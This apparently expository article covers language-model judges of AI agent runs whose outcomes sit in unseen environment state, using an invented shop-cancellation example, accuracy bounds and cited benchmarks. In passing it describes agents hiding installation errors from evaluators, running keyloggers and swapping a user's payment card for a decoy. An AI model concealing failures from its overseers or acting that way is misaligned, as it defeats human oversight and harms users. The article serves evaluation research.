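# Judging AI agents with language models when the outcome is not visible in the transcript

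## What a judge sees and what it has to decide

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, running commands or clicking through windows. It reads the result of each action and continues until it reports that it has finished or runs out of steps. An agent that reports it has finished may not have succeeded, and increasingly a second language model, called a *judge*, assesses whether it did. The judge reads evidence about the run and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. Most judges read the *transcript* (many papers say "trajectory"), which records the instructions, the agent's messages and actions, and the tool outputs or screenshots it received.

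The outcome the user asked for often lies outside the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A judge with only the transcript has to infer the reservation from the message. Other entries in the transcript sometimes make that inference safe, but sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the reservation exists.

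### Why language models do the judging

Human verdicts remain the reference, but You, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* that labelling by hand is slow and expensive, and that labellers disagree. Automatic formulas such as BLEU, which scores a translation against reference translations, are fast and repeatable, but they only work when someone can write down the target in advance. For agents, the equivalent is a hand-written test for each task. In *PRORE*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) count more than 116 such tests in AndroidWorld, a set of test tasks for agents that operate phones, and more than 150 in WindowsAgentArena, a similar set for PCs. They accept that the tests are accurate but object that writing enough of them for large-scale training takes too much labour.

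A language model needs only a prompt to act as a judge, and the same prompt works on any number of runs. It can also recognise a success that the test's author did not foresee. But Anthropic notes that these graders vary from one reading to the next, cost more than graders written in code, and need calibration against human graders.

Developers use the verdict in two ways. The first is to score an agent by running it on a few hundred tasks and comparing its pass rate with that of last month's version or a competitor. The second is as a *reward*, the number that training aims to increase. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Filtering is a milder form of the second use. *ENVS* (2026), a training method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, keeps the runs that its verifier accepts and trains on those.

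A *false pass* is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a *false fail* is a successful run that it rejects. The two can cancel in a score, since ten of each still give the correct pass rate, but they do not cancel in the same way in training, where every false pass rewards the behaviour that produced it.

### State, observation and transcript

The *environment state* is everything true of the system the agent acted on, such as its files, database rows, settings and pending jobs. The usual formal description of a run is a partially observable Markov decision process, which *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of desktop agents that work across several applications, adopts as the standard one. At step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, say a screenshot, and takes an action $a_t$. The system moves to a new state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$ and the agent gets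 a new observation. The run leaves behind the sequence

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T).$$

The transcript is the user's instruction followed by this sequence. It does not include the states themselves. The *latent state* is the part of the state that the observations do not show.

The state a judge cannot see may be in several places. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking the work of computer-using agents, separates the recorded trajectory from the machine's current surface (what a fresh screenshot would show) and from its persisted state. Persisted state consists of files, application databases and stored settings, which may keep effects the interface does not display. *OpenComputer* (2026) points out that success in a terminal may depend on intermediate files or on lines that have scrolled out of the window. A judge that sees only the visible part has to guess the rest. *ENVS* notes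 that actions can have delayed effects, so the last screenshot may have been taken before the change that decides whether the task succeeded.

*Partial observability* means that what an observer sees depends on the state but does not determine it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the mathematics for human evaluators, which also applies to a model that reads the same material. An observation function maps each state to what the evaluator sees. Even when this function is deterministic, an observation is ambiguous if several states produce it. In the paper's example, an agent installs graphics drivers from the command line and can redirect error messages to a location that discards them. An evaluator who sees no error cannot tell whether the agent left the system untouched or hid the error from a failed installation.

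Most ambiguity about the final state is harmless. For example, a transcript never shows the exact contents of a server's cache, but whether a refund succeeded does not depend on them. Let $Y(s)$ be 1 if final state $s$ satisfies the task and 0 if it does not. Ambiguity does harm when a transcript fits two final states $s$ and $s'$ with $Y(s)=1$ and $Y(s')=0$. A judge that reads only the transcript cannot tell which state occurred, however carefully it reads, and this limits the accuracy of every such judge.

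### Order 1042

A customer of an invented online shop wants its customer-service agent to cancel order 1042, refund the card used to pay for it, and leave a second order, 1043, unchanged. The agent does the following.

| Step | Agent's action | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up the customer by email | customer number; open orders 1042 and 1043 |
| 2 | opens order 1042 | pending; €80; card ending 4417 |
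| 3 | calls the cancellation tool on 1042, refund to original card | "ok" |
| 4 | tells the customer that it is done | (end of run) |

In the transcript, the agent found the right order, chose the right refund option and got no error. The two databases below are both consistent with this transcript.

| Record after the run | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 | cancelled | cancelled |
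| Refund for 1042 | €80 to card ending 4417 | €80 in store credit |
| Order 1043 | pending | cancelled |

State A is a success. State B fails on two of the three requests, and ordinary software could produce it. The card may have expired, so the payment service fell back on store credit. The warehouse may have merged the two orders into one shipment, which the tool then cancelled. If the tools are deterministic, A and B must have started from different states. The expired card or the merged shipment was already there before the first step, in records that the agent never opened. The judge can go wrong even if the agent is honest, because the agent reported success based on the same "ok" that the judge reads.

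The published benchmark most similar to this shop is the retail half of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). An agent serves a simulated customer, neither of them can see the database, and only calls to a fixed set of tools can read or change it. The tool for exchanging items returns the whole updated order record, so that record appears in the transcript. A cancellation tool built the same way could have shown any judge the store credit for order 1042, though it would still have shown nothing about order 1043. Whoever writes the tools therefore partly decides how much of the state stays latent.

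Under the shop's policy, the refund for a cancelled order goes to the original payment method, immediately for a gift card and within 5 to 7 business days otherwise. So if the customer paid by credit or debit card, even in state A the shop has only ordered the refund. On the day of the run, nobody can check whether the €80 will reach the customer's account.

The same difficulty arises with agents that work through a screen, even when no database is involved. Dai and colleagues describe a phone agent asked to take two photos. The screenshots of the run do not show whether the photos exist, and according to the paper, even a human evaluator could not reliably tell from them. Screenshots taken at fixed intervals can also miss the moment when something changed. Opening the photo gallery shows whether the agent took the photos, if one knows which pictures are new. In the paper's illustration,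 this check finds two photos taken since 11:00. ProRe, the system the paper proposes, sends a second agent to make this kind of check.

### Three ways of deciding

A *passive judge* decides using only the material it is given. A *state check* is code that reads the environment after the run and tests stated conditions. A *probing judge* is a language model that can query or operate the environment before it decides.

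You and colleagues write the passive judge as a function,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

where $x$ is the thing under evaluation, $C$ is the supplied context and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. For order 1042, $x$ is the four-step transcript and $C$ might hold the shop's refund policy and a list of criteria. The prompts that implement this function are short. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kinds of judges, prints one for agents on graphical interfaces: it contains the instruction and the trajectory, asks the model to be neutral, to look for errors and to explain its reasoning, and then requires a final verdict of either TRUE or FALSE. There is no third answer for a run that the transcript cannot settle. Since $x$ and $C$ are identical in states A and B, such a judge gives both the same verdict, apart from random variation in its sampling, and is wrong about one of them.

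In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk, took correct runs and planted a single fault in each, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Many of these faults leave the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that reads only the customer's request and that reply gets the same input for the faulty run as for the correct one. With sampling randomness switched off, this judge gave both runs the same verdict, stated confidence and rationale in all 151 such pairs. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

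So it matters where the missing fact was. At Mohammadi's refund desk, it was in the transcript, but the judge had received a shortened version. Giving the judge the full transcript would fix that and only use more tokens. For order 1042, the judge already has the full transcript, so the same fix won't help.

A state check would read three records and test whether order 1042 has the status "cancelled", €80 is being sent to the card ending 4417, and order 1043 is unchanged since before the run. This would immediately distinguish A from B, but someone has to write the check and think to include order 1043.

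The formula for the probing judge is longer because the judge works in a loop. You et al. give one, and the version below uses $f_t$ for the judge's findings so far to distinguish them from the environment state $s_t$.

$$q_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid f_t), \qquad z_t = \Omega(q_t), \qquad f_{t+1} = u(f_t, q_t, z_t), \qquad \hat{y} = g(f_T).$$

The initial findings $f_0$ contain the transcript and any context that came with it. The judge uses a policy $\pi$ to choose each check $q_t$ based on its findings so far. The check returns a result $z_t$, the update $u$ adds it to the findings, and after $T$ rounds $g$ turns the findings into a verdict. When a check queries the live system, facts from outside the transcript enter through $\Omega$. In the order 1042 example, one query on order 1043 returns "pending" in state A and "cancelled" in state B, so the judge's findings differ between the two states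 from then on.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which also concerns agents on graphical interfaces, records a run of the loop on a real desktop. The task was to switch on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu machine, and according to the transcript the agent had clicked the toggle. The verifying agent first looked at two of the saved screenshots and found nothing decisive. It then operated the interface itself and ran several shell commands to read the system settings, which a passive judge could not have done, and concluded with high confidence that the task had failed.

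"Agent-as-a-judge", the common name for this family, also covers judges that don't probe the environment. Under the definition in the survey by You and colleagues, a judge qualifies if at least one of its operations gathers evidence, verifies something specific, or reassesses a judgment based on another check's findings. A panel of models that debate one transcript can meet that definition even if no member can look up order 1043. When a verdict depends on latent state, the important property is access to the environment.

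It helps to sort evaluators by what they read and by whether code or a language model does the reading, as *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) does. The paper treats the transcript and the environment state as two *evidence channels*, and either code or a language model can read either channel. Yao and colleagues, for example, use code to compare the final database with a goal state and to search the agent's messages for figures that the customer needed to hear.

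The transcript and the environment's state can each reveal a problem that the other does not. In an example from Setia and colleagues, an agent emails a slide deck to exactly the group the user named, but the group includes an outside address. Only the group's membership list shows this, and the agent never opened it. Conversely, suppose the shop required agents to get an explicit yes before cancelling anything. The agent in the table never asked, so its run would break the rules in state A as well, but the database would not show it.

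### Judge biases are a separate problem

Most research on language models as judges has studied a different set of faults. Mohammadi lists documented faults, including position bias (when comparing two answers, the judge favours one because of its position), verbosity bias (it favours the longer answer) and self-preference (it favours its own text). All of these distort how a judge uses the evidence it has. An earlier survey with the same title, by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), already distinguished such biases from a passive judge's inability to check its assessment against the real system.

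Bias and missing evidence need different repairs. A biased judge may still pass the run in state B after seeing the full database, because the closing message is long and confident, while removing the bias does not help a judge see order 1043 if it has only the transcript. A developer can detect verbosity bias by padding the closing message, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the verdict changes. The corresponding test for missing evidence is to change the database and leave the transcript alone, but a passive judge's verdict cannot reflect that change.

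A third source of error is the judge's lack of knowledge. Dai and colleagues argue that general-purpose models know too little about particular apps to interpret their screens well, and You and colleagues add that a judge may not know certain facts, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Further training or a search engine can fill these gaps, but neither can reveal which account received the €80, because only the shop's own records contain that information.

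## Testing whether the transcript can settle the verdict

Before building a judge, a developer can look for pairs of states like A and B of order 1042, which are consistent with the same transcript but require different verdicts. This requires knowledge of the task and the software the agent operates, but no model or labelled runs. If the developer finds such a pair, the judge needs evidence from outside the transcript to settle that part of the verdict.

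### Looking for two states

The developer first lists the success conditions, including what should stay unchanged. For each condition, the developer names the state variable that decides it, as exactly as "the destination of the refund for order 1042" rather than just "the refund". The developer then looks for a line in the transcript where the system reported that variable after the last event that could have changed it. If there is no such line, the developer writes down a value that would make the run a failure and asks whether the transcript could still have read exactly the same. For order 1042, the result looks like this.

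| Condition | Deciding variable | Evidence in the transcript | Failing state with the same transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1042 is cancelled | status of order 1042 | "ok" from the tool | the tool queued the request and the warehouse refused it later |
| €80 goes back to the card | destination of the refund | "ok"; card number in step 2 | store credit, because the card had expired |
| Order 1043 is unchanged | record of order 1043 | listed as open in step 1 | cancelled along with a merged shipment |
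| The agent asked before cancelling | the agent's messages | all of the agent's messages | none |

The last row is the hypothetical rule from earlier that an agent must get an explicit yes from the customer. A passive judge can decide that condition because it concerns the messages themselves. The other three conditions need evidence from outside the transcript. The test therefore gives a separate result for each condition, and a single task can need both kinds of evidence.

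The failing state has to be one that the software can produce. A disk fault could corrupt any record after any message, so a developer who counted such faults would reject every transcript. Reading the cancellation tool's code might show that the tool returns "ok" only after the payment service confirms a refund to the card. That would rule out the failing state in the second row, and the "ok" would then settle the condition.

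Developers who have a test copy of the environment can search for pairs by replaying runs. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), a study of judges that read images as well as text, does this in a simulator. A planner first produces a successful run. The simulator then changes one local detail of the state, repeats the same actions, and checks its own records to confirm that the second run failed. The change may alter the pictures, so the two runs have the same actions but not always the same observations. For the two-states test, a developer would keep only the pairs whose observations also match. In the invented shop, the developer would mark the card as expired in a test database, repeat the agent's four steps, and compare the two transcripts line by line.

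A model can draft the list of conditions from the task instruction and the first and last screenshots, as in *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A condition might be that an output file exists or that a configuration entry has a certain value. The paper also sorts the 321 desktop runs in its benchmark by the evidence each task needs. For 40 runs, the interface usually shows the result. Another 89 depend on settings or preferences outside the screenshot, and 192 require inspecting a generated file. The benchmark deliberately emphasises the last two kinds, so the proportions do not describe desktop work in general.

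Whether the transcript can settle the verdict also depends on what the judge has to decide. *DiagEval* (2026) studies agents that test software by operating its interface. When such an agent cannot complete a task, the software may have a defect, or the agent may have overlooked a route that works. A single failed run is consistent with both explanations, a problem the paper calls the "single-trajectory identifiability gap". The transcript can therefore show that a run failed without showing why. DiagEval returns to selected points in the failed run and tries other routes from there.

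### The accuracy ceiling

Finding a pair shows that errors are possible, but the developer also needs to know how many to expect. Let $X$ be everything the judge receives, and let $Y$ be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. For a particular transcript $x$, write

$$p(x) = P(Y = 1 \mid X = x)$$

for the share of runs with that transcript that succeed. Suppose a judge passes $x$ with probability $r(x)$. It is then correct with probability

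$$r(x)\,p(x) + (1 - r(x))\,(1 - p(x)).$$

This is a weighted average of $p(x)$ and $1-p(x)$, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Averaging over all transcripts gives the ceiling:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{p(X),\, 1 - p(X)\}\big].$$

A judge achieves the highest possible accuracy if it passes every transcript with $p(x)$, the probability that the run succeeded given transcript $x$, above one half and fails the rest. A transcript that settles the verdict has $p(x)$ equal to 0 or 1 and doesn't lower this maximum. If success and failure are equally likely given the transcript, every judge is limited to 50% accuracy on those runs. *TTSE* (2026) proves the same bound for agents. If two hidden conditions are equally likely and require different actions, and the context contains no information about which one holds, no policy, randomised or not, succeeds more than half the time.

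For a worked example, suppose 60% of runs succeed. The transcript looks clean in 90% of the successes and in 50% of the failures, and nothing else in it helps predict the outcome. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean transcript | 540 | 200 | 740 |
| Visible trouble | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The best possible judge passes every clean transcript, which is correct 540 times, and fails every transcript with visible trouble, which is correct 200 times. That is 740 correct verdicts out of 1,000, so no judge can exceed 74% accuracy. Passing every run without reading it would give 60%. The best judge's 260 errors are 200 false passes and 60 false fails, so it still accepts half of the failed runs.

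The accuracy ceiling depends on the agent's success rate, and it can rise even as the judge catches fewer failures. If the agent improves until 85% of its runs succeed, and the shares of successes and failures with clean transcripts stay the same, then 85 successes and 75 failures per 1,000 runs show visible trouble. Because most of those runs are now successes, the most accurate rule is to pass every run. Accuracy rises to 85%, but the judge catches no failures.

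Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. It is the average of the share of successes that the judge passes and the share of failures that it rejects, so a judge that passes everything scores 0.5. In the example, the best possible value is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70, whatever the success rate. The best verdict also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false pass does three times as much harm as a false fail, the judge should pass a run only when its chance of success is above 75%. Runs with clean transcripts in the first version of the example succeed 73% of the time, so rejecting every run does the least harm.

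In practice $p(x)$ is unknown and can't be estimated from transcripts alone, so someone has to read the final state for a sample of runs. The developer can then group runs with similar transcripts, such as all those that end with "ok" and no later check of the order, and count the successes in each group. If 41 of 50 such runs succeeded, the estimated ceiling on accuracy for that group is 82%. This estimate is too low if grouping runs discards details that would have helped predict the outcome. The ceiling is also at least as high as the accuracy of any existing judge on the same kind of runs, apart from sampling error.

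### What more reasoning and background knowledge can add

The ceiling applies to judges of any size because processing an input cannot increase the information it carries about something else, a result called the *data-processing inequality*. A passive judge's verdict depends on the latent state only through the material the judge receives, so the verdict cannot contain more information about that state than the material does. Longer reasoning, a summary written before the verdict, a majority vote over ten readings, and a debate among several models cannot raise the ceiling, though they can bring a poor judge closer to it. A vote, for example, removes some of the random variation between readings.

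Background knowledge is harder to classify because it comes from the judge, not the transcript. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes it as a second channel of information that is partial and unreliable. It can be useful for public facts. For example, a judge that has learned the boiling point of ethanol can correct a wrong figure without looking it up.

Knowledge helps less when the outcome depends on the private state of one system. A judge that knows how the cancellation tool works may rule out some of the states that seemed possible. If it knows that 5% of the shop's refunds end up as store credit, it can pass clean runs and expect to be right about the refund 95% of the time, but it would still pass every run in the other 5%. Training on labelled runs also teaches a judge how often a type of transcript goes with success. This helps it approach the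 ceiling, but it still can't tell which of two identical transcripts came from the failure.

### Where state hides

A developer looking for a second state can start with what the screen leaves out. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of WebArena, a set of test websites where the agent sees only the active tab or a limited part of the page. Success may depend on a ticked box further down the form that never appears in view. This problem is more common in graphical interfaces than on command lines because, as Setia and colleagues point out, the effect of a shell command can be read from the command itself, unlike the effect of a click. Exported files are also hidden. Shi and colleagues describe a task that involves exporting a presentation to the desktop as an image called res.png. A judge cannot tell from the application window whether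 that file exists and has the right contents.

A variable can change between two observations or after the last one, so a correct value in step 2 does not show that the value was still correct in step 9. For example, a customer may edit an order on a phone while the agent is working on it, or a background process may overwrite a setting that the agent has just saved. A later observation of the same variable would reveal either change, so the procedure calls for a line *after* the last event that could have changed the variable.

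Side effects are easy to miss because they change records that aren't mentioned in the task. In business software, changing one field can start an automatic workflow that changes others. *World of Workflows* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 234 tasks involving such hidden workflows. In 50 of them an agent has to act, and in 67 a model has to predict the resulting audit records. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks were partially observable in principle, but an agent could usually complete their tasks using only what it had observed. If that is right, a judge's good results on those benchmarks may not carry over to a company's live systems. The cancellation of order 1043 is a side effect of this kind, and the developer finds it only by asking what else the cancellation tool can change.

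Even a judge that can read the environment can miss delayed effects. In one of the keylogging tasks that Setia and colleagues used to test judges of harmful behaviour, the effect had not yet occurred when the judge inspected the machine. They note that no judge can decide such a case by reading the state at a finite time. The judge can either wait or assess something that already exists, such as the scheduled job. For the card refund, the success condition should therefore refer to the refund instruction rather than the arrival of the money.

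When an agent deletes something, the transcript may record a fact that the final state lacks. In another task from the same study, the agent erased documents. A judge that saw only the final state could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, but the transcript recorded the deletion command. Overwriting creates the opposite problem. When an agent replaced a user's saved payment card with a decoy, the transcript showed an ordinary write and did not reveal the substitution. A copy of the state from before the run would help in both cases. The judge also needs one to check that order 1043 stayed unchanged, because that means comparing the order before and after the run.

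What an action means depends on permissions and memberships that aren't part of the action itself, as with the outside address in the slide-deck example. Similarly, a file saved in a shared folder inherits the folder's access settings. The transcript gives the folder's name, but the list of people who can open it is stored elsewhere.

Giving the judge the whole state would remove all of these gaps but is rarely possible. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) considers an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the state may include millions of files, service configurations and system logs. That is too much for a model's context, and access rules may forbid reading parts of it. The list of deciding variables is therefore still useful after the test, because it shows which few records someone should fetch (three for order 1042).

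### Absent evidence and untracked evidence

Sometimes a judge misses a fact that the transcript does contain. Suppose an agent refunds €50 of an €80 order in step 3 and another €40 in step 19, and the tool confirms both amounts. No single line shows an overpayment, but the refunds add up to €90. The two-states test yields no pair here, because the customer has received €10 too much in every final state consistent with the transcript. A judge that passes this run has failed to keep track of the evidence in the transcript.

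*Agentic Reward Modeling* draws the same distinction for agents on graphical interfaces. Decisive evidence may be diluted among dozens of steps, or it may be missing from the screenshots. Both faults produce false passes, so they can look the same in a table of results, but they need different repairs. If the evidence is present but the judge loses track of it, a developer can compute a running record of the important variables, such as the total refunded so far, and give it to the judge with the transcript. Shortening the transcript or having the judge check one condition at a time may also help. If the evidence is absent, these changes do nothing, and the developer has to add tools that return the updated record, logs from the service itself, a state check, or a judge that can query the environment.

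The kind of fault a judge has also depends on how much of the transcript it receives. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of policy violations by agents in business workflows, compares two evaluators on the same final action. One sees the policy and the action with its full arguments. The other also sees the earlier steps and the environment context, and reconstructs the state of the workflow from them before deciding. The difference between their detection rates measures how much the reconstructed state contributes. When an action breaks a rule only because of an earlier step, the first evaluator lacks the information to decide whether it is a violation, while the second has to keep track of what happened earlier.

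To diagnose an existing judge, a developer can collect runs that it wrongly passed and give the full transcripts to a person with plenty of time. If the person can prove the failure from particular lines, the judge did not track evidence that was there; otherwise, the evidence was probably absent. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* applies a related check to successful runs. It removes selected early evidence from a run without changing the outcome and observes the effect on the judge's verdict. A judge that gives the same confident verdict with and without that evidence was not relying on it.

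Third, the judge may notice the problem but give a verdict that does not reflect it. This happened with a food-ordering agent in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), where the scoring form had no category for most such defects.

### An experiment that withheld the source

Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much worse a judge does without the deciding evidence. They checked texts against their sources rather than testing agents in live systems. This let them isolate the effect by having the same model judge the same text with the same prompt twice, once without the material the text had to follow (the "blind" judge) and once with it (the "informed" judge).

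The test used seven public datasets. RAGTruth contains answers based on retrieved passages, WMT-MQM contains translations, and FRANK contains news summaries. LLM-AggreFact contains claims to verify against documents, and HaluEval covers question answering, dialogue and summarisation. IFEval tests whether a response follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and GSM8K contains arithmetic problems. The withheld material was the task itself for IFEval and GSM8K, and the passage, article, original sentence or supporting knowledge for the other datasets.

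In one RAGTruth case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not allow an estimate. The judge read this reply three times without seeing the passages and found no error. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply because one passage quoted $100 to $300 per square foot.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact with and without the source document. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, but without the document the choice of judge changed balanced accuracy by at most 0.022. On RAGTruth, Opus without the source also scored below Gemini Flash with it (0.217 against 0.336 on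 F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are correct). Kumar et al. warn that results from three judges show a plateau over a narrow range and do not establish a limit for all judges working without the document. The result still matches the argument from the data-processing inequality, and the small margin above chance shows that background knowledge and the wording of a claim helped these judges very little.

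Missing evidence sometimes made the judge too strict instead of too lenient. On FRANK's news summaries, the judge without the source article flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769. So a developer cannot assume that a judge without the deciding evidence will make only false passes.

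On HaluEval's questions, the blind judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.790 when it did not see the question and 0.645 when it did. The paper suggests that seeing the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer from background knowledge and mark down answers that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment does not isolate that cause.

More evidence did not always help. On HaluEval's long-document summaries, giving the judge the source document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The judge apparently could not use a document that long, which would make this a case of untracked evidence. In translations from English into two other languages, adding the source sentence lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points.

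The type of evidence mattered too. Showing the judge a correct reference summary alongside the article cut balanced accuracy on FRANK from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge began to flag accurate sentences that the reference did not mention. A reference answer helped on HaluEval's questions, which have a single correct answer. On RAGTruth, giving the judge a passage from a different question raised its false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

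The judge needed only a small part of the right source. Kumar and colleagues call a view of the evidence adequate if any two situations that look the same in it deserve the same verdict, whatever the output. This is the two-states condition again, and it lets a developer discard everything that does not affect a verdict. In their test on RAGTruth's questions, the judge found 90.8% of the errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim (11% of the source in total), compared with 92.7% when given the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed the target they had set in advance. Removing those sentences and keeping the rest nearly tripled the false alarms. For an agent's environment, the equivalent would be to fetch only the three records for order 1042, though finding the right records in a live system may be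 harder than finding the right sentences in a passage.

The company wrote down 83 testable predictions before the runs they concerned. Of the 81 it tested, 32 met their numerical threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from theory failed, but the contrast between blind and informed judges held up in most tests. The predictions were in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm when the company wrote them.

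### Acting on an uninformed judge's feedback

The same study also tested what happens when a system acts on the judge's complaints. A model wrote a response, a judge listed the defects, and the model revised it. A program or an answer key then scored the revision, so the judge's errors could not affect the scoring. The exception was HaluEval, where a small language model decided some of the cases that text matching could not. The IFEval experiment covered 1,080 responses with 1,664 constraints in total. The table shows the share of constraints or answers that were correct after one round of revision.

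| Feedback given to the model | IFEval | HaluEval questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Complaints from the blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Complaints from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Failures found by the scoring program or answer key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the model did better with no complaints than with the blind judge's complaints. When told only to revise, it repaired 98 constraints and broke 56. With the blind judge's complaints, it repaired 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the other 146 were broken by edits meant to fix something else. Over three rounds of fresh judging, the share of constraints met in a subset of 300 responses fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then 70.6%, then 68.3%.

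The blind judge in this test was unusually handicapped because it had seen neither the instruction nor the list of constraints. In an extra experiment outside the written predictions, the judge saw the user's request with only the constraints removed, as if they were in a system prompt it had not received. Its feedback still lowered the pass rate by 8 points. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting knowledge, which is closer to ordinary use. The model lost about 4 points there, but it also lost 3 when simply told to revise, so most of the drop may have come from revision itself. The harm from revision is clearer on GSM8K, where the model broke 69 of 265 correct solutions when told to revise without being given a reason.

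Judges that had the evidence did not always give useful feedback. The judge in the table was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on GSM8K its criticism slightly lowered the model's results even when the judge was given the problem. When Kumar and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the informed judge improved results on all three datasets, by 7 points on IFEval, 16 on HaluEval and 6 on GSM8K. The blind Haiku judge lowered results on all three.

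## Measuring how often a transcript-only judge is wrong

The two-states test shows where a judge can go wrong, but to learn how often it does, a developer has to compare its verdicts with known outcomes. The comparison should use runs drawn at random from those the judge will assess in practice, with the same agent, tasks and transcript format, because a change in any of these can change the error rates.

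### Labelling runs from the environment state

For each sampled run, someone finds the true outcome by reading the variables that decide it in the environment. In the invented shop, they copy the database before and after the run, because a later run or a background job may overwrite the records, and look up the three records for order 1042. In the phone tests of *VeriCUA*, a program records the apps' storage before each run and saves a snapshot of the whole device afterwards, so anyone can repeat a check on the same end state. Someone still has to use the transcript to label conditions about the agent's own messages.

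The person labelling should not see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of whether recommended items exist in a shop's catalogue, used a form that displayed the verdict, which by the paper's own account pulled the labels towards it. The labelling form also needs an option for runs whose outcome can't be determined. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), which reviews 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, has an "insufficient evidence" category alongside agent failure, evaluator error and broken task.

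Suppose the labelled sample contains 100 successes and 100 failures, and the judge passes 95 of the successes and 40 of the failures. Its *false-fail rate* is 5% and its *false-pass rate* is 40%. Many papers report the share of successes accepted (95%) as *recall* or *sensitivity*, and the share of failures rejected (60%) as *specificity*. *Precision* is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, here 95 of 135, or 70%. It also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 20% of an agent's runs succeed, a judge with these error rates has a precision of 37%, because there are more failures for it to accept.

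A single accuracy figure can fail to show that a judge is useless. Mohammadi gave a smaller model every step of the runs at the simulated refund desk, and it flagged all 100 correct runs. Counting only the faults it caught would not have revealed this. In the catalogue audit, the judge's 8 false positives and 16 false negatives partly cancelled out, so the reported rate shifted by only 4 percentage points.

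The developer should also report error rates by type of task. The catalogue judge was wrong on 2.3% of film recommendations, 7.5% of Yelp recommendations and 21.8% of Amazon recommendations. It makes sense to group an agent's tasks by where the deciding evidence is, such as on the screen, in a settings file or in another customer's record.

### Labels made from the same transcript

Many validation studies compare the judge's verdicts with labels from people who read the same transcript. For order 1042, such a person would label the run a success, and the judge would agree. In state B both are wrong, but the study counts the judge's verdict as correct. Agreement with these labels measures how well the judge reads the transcript but misses the errors caused by latent state.

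For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues had nine graduate students label 931 phone runs from the instruction, screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning. Pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers also examined 48 runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong when GPT-5-mini was the judge. They attributed the errors in seven of these runs to state changes that the screenshots did not show. The labellers had the same screenshots, so it is hard to know whether they or the judges were right about those seven runs without checking the phone's storage.

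Human annotators also miss defects that are visible in the transcript. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9. They disagreed on 8, and in 7 of those one annotator had missed a real defect.

Labels from the environment state also contain errors, because a state check may omit a condition or reject a valid result. A person should therefore review runs where the judge and the state check disagree. When *VeriCUA*'s verifier disagreed with the reference labels on recorded runs, a second model that wasn't told the source of each verdict agreed with the verifier in 63% of the flagged cases. The second model can also be wrong, so this figure only suggests how many labels were faulty.

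### How many runs to label

The precision of a false-pass rate depends on the number of labelled *failures*. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula, gives the following 95% confidence intervals for a judge that passes 40% of the failures.

| Labelled failures | Failures the judge passed | 95% interval for the false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
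| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 200 | 80 | 33% to 47% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

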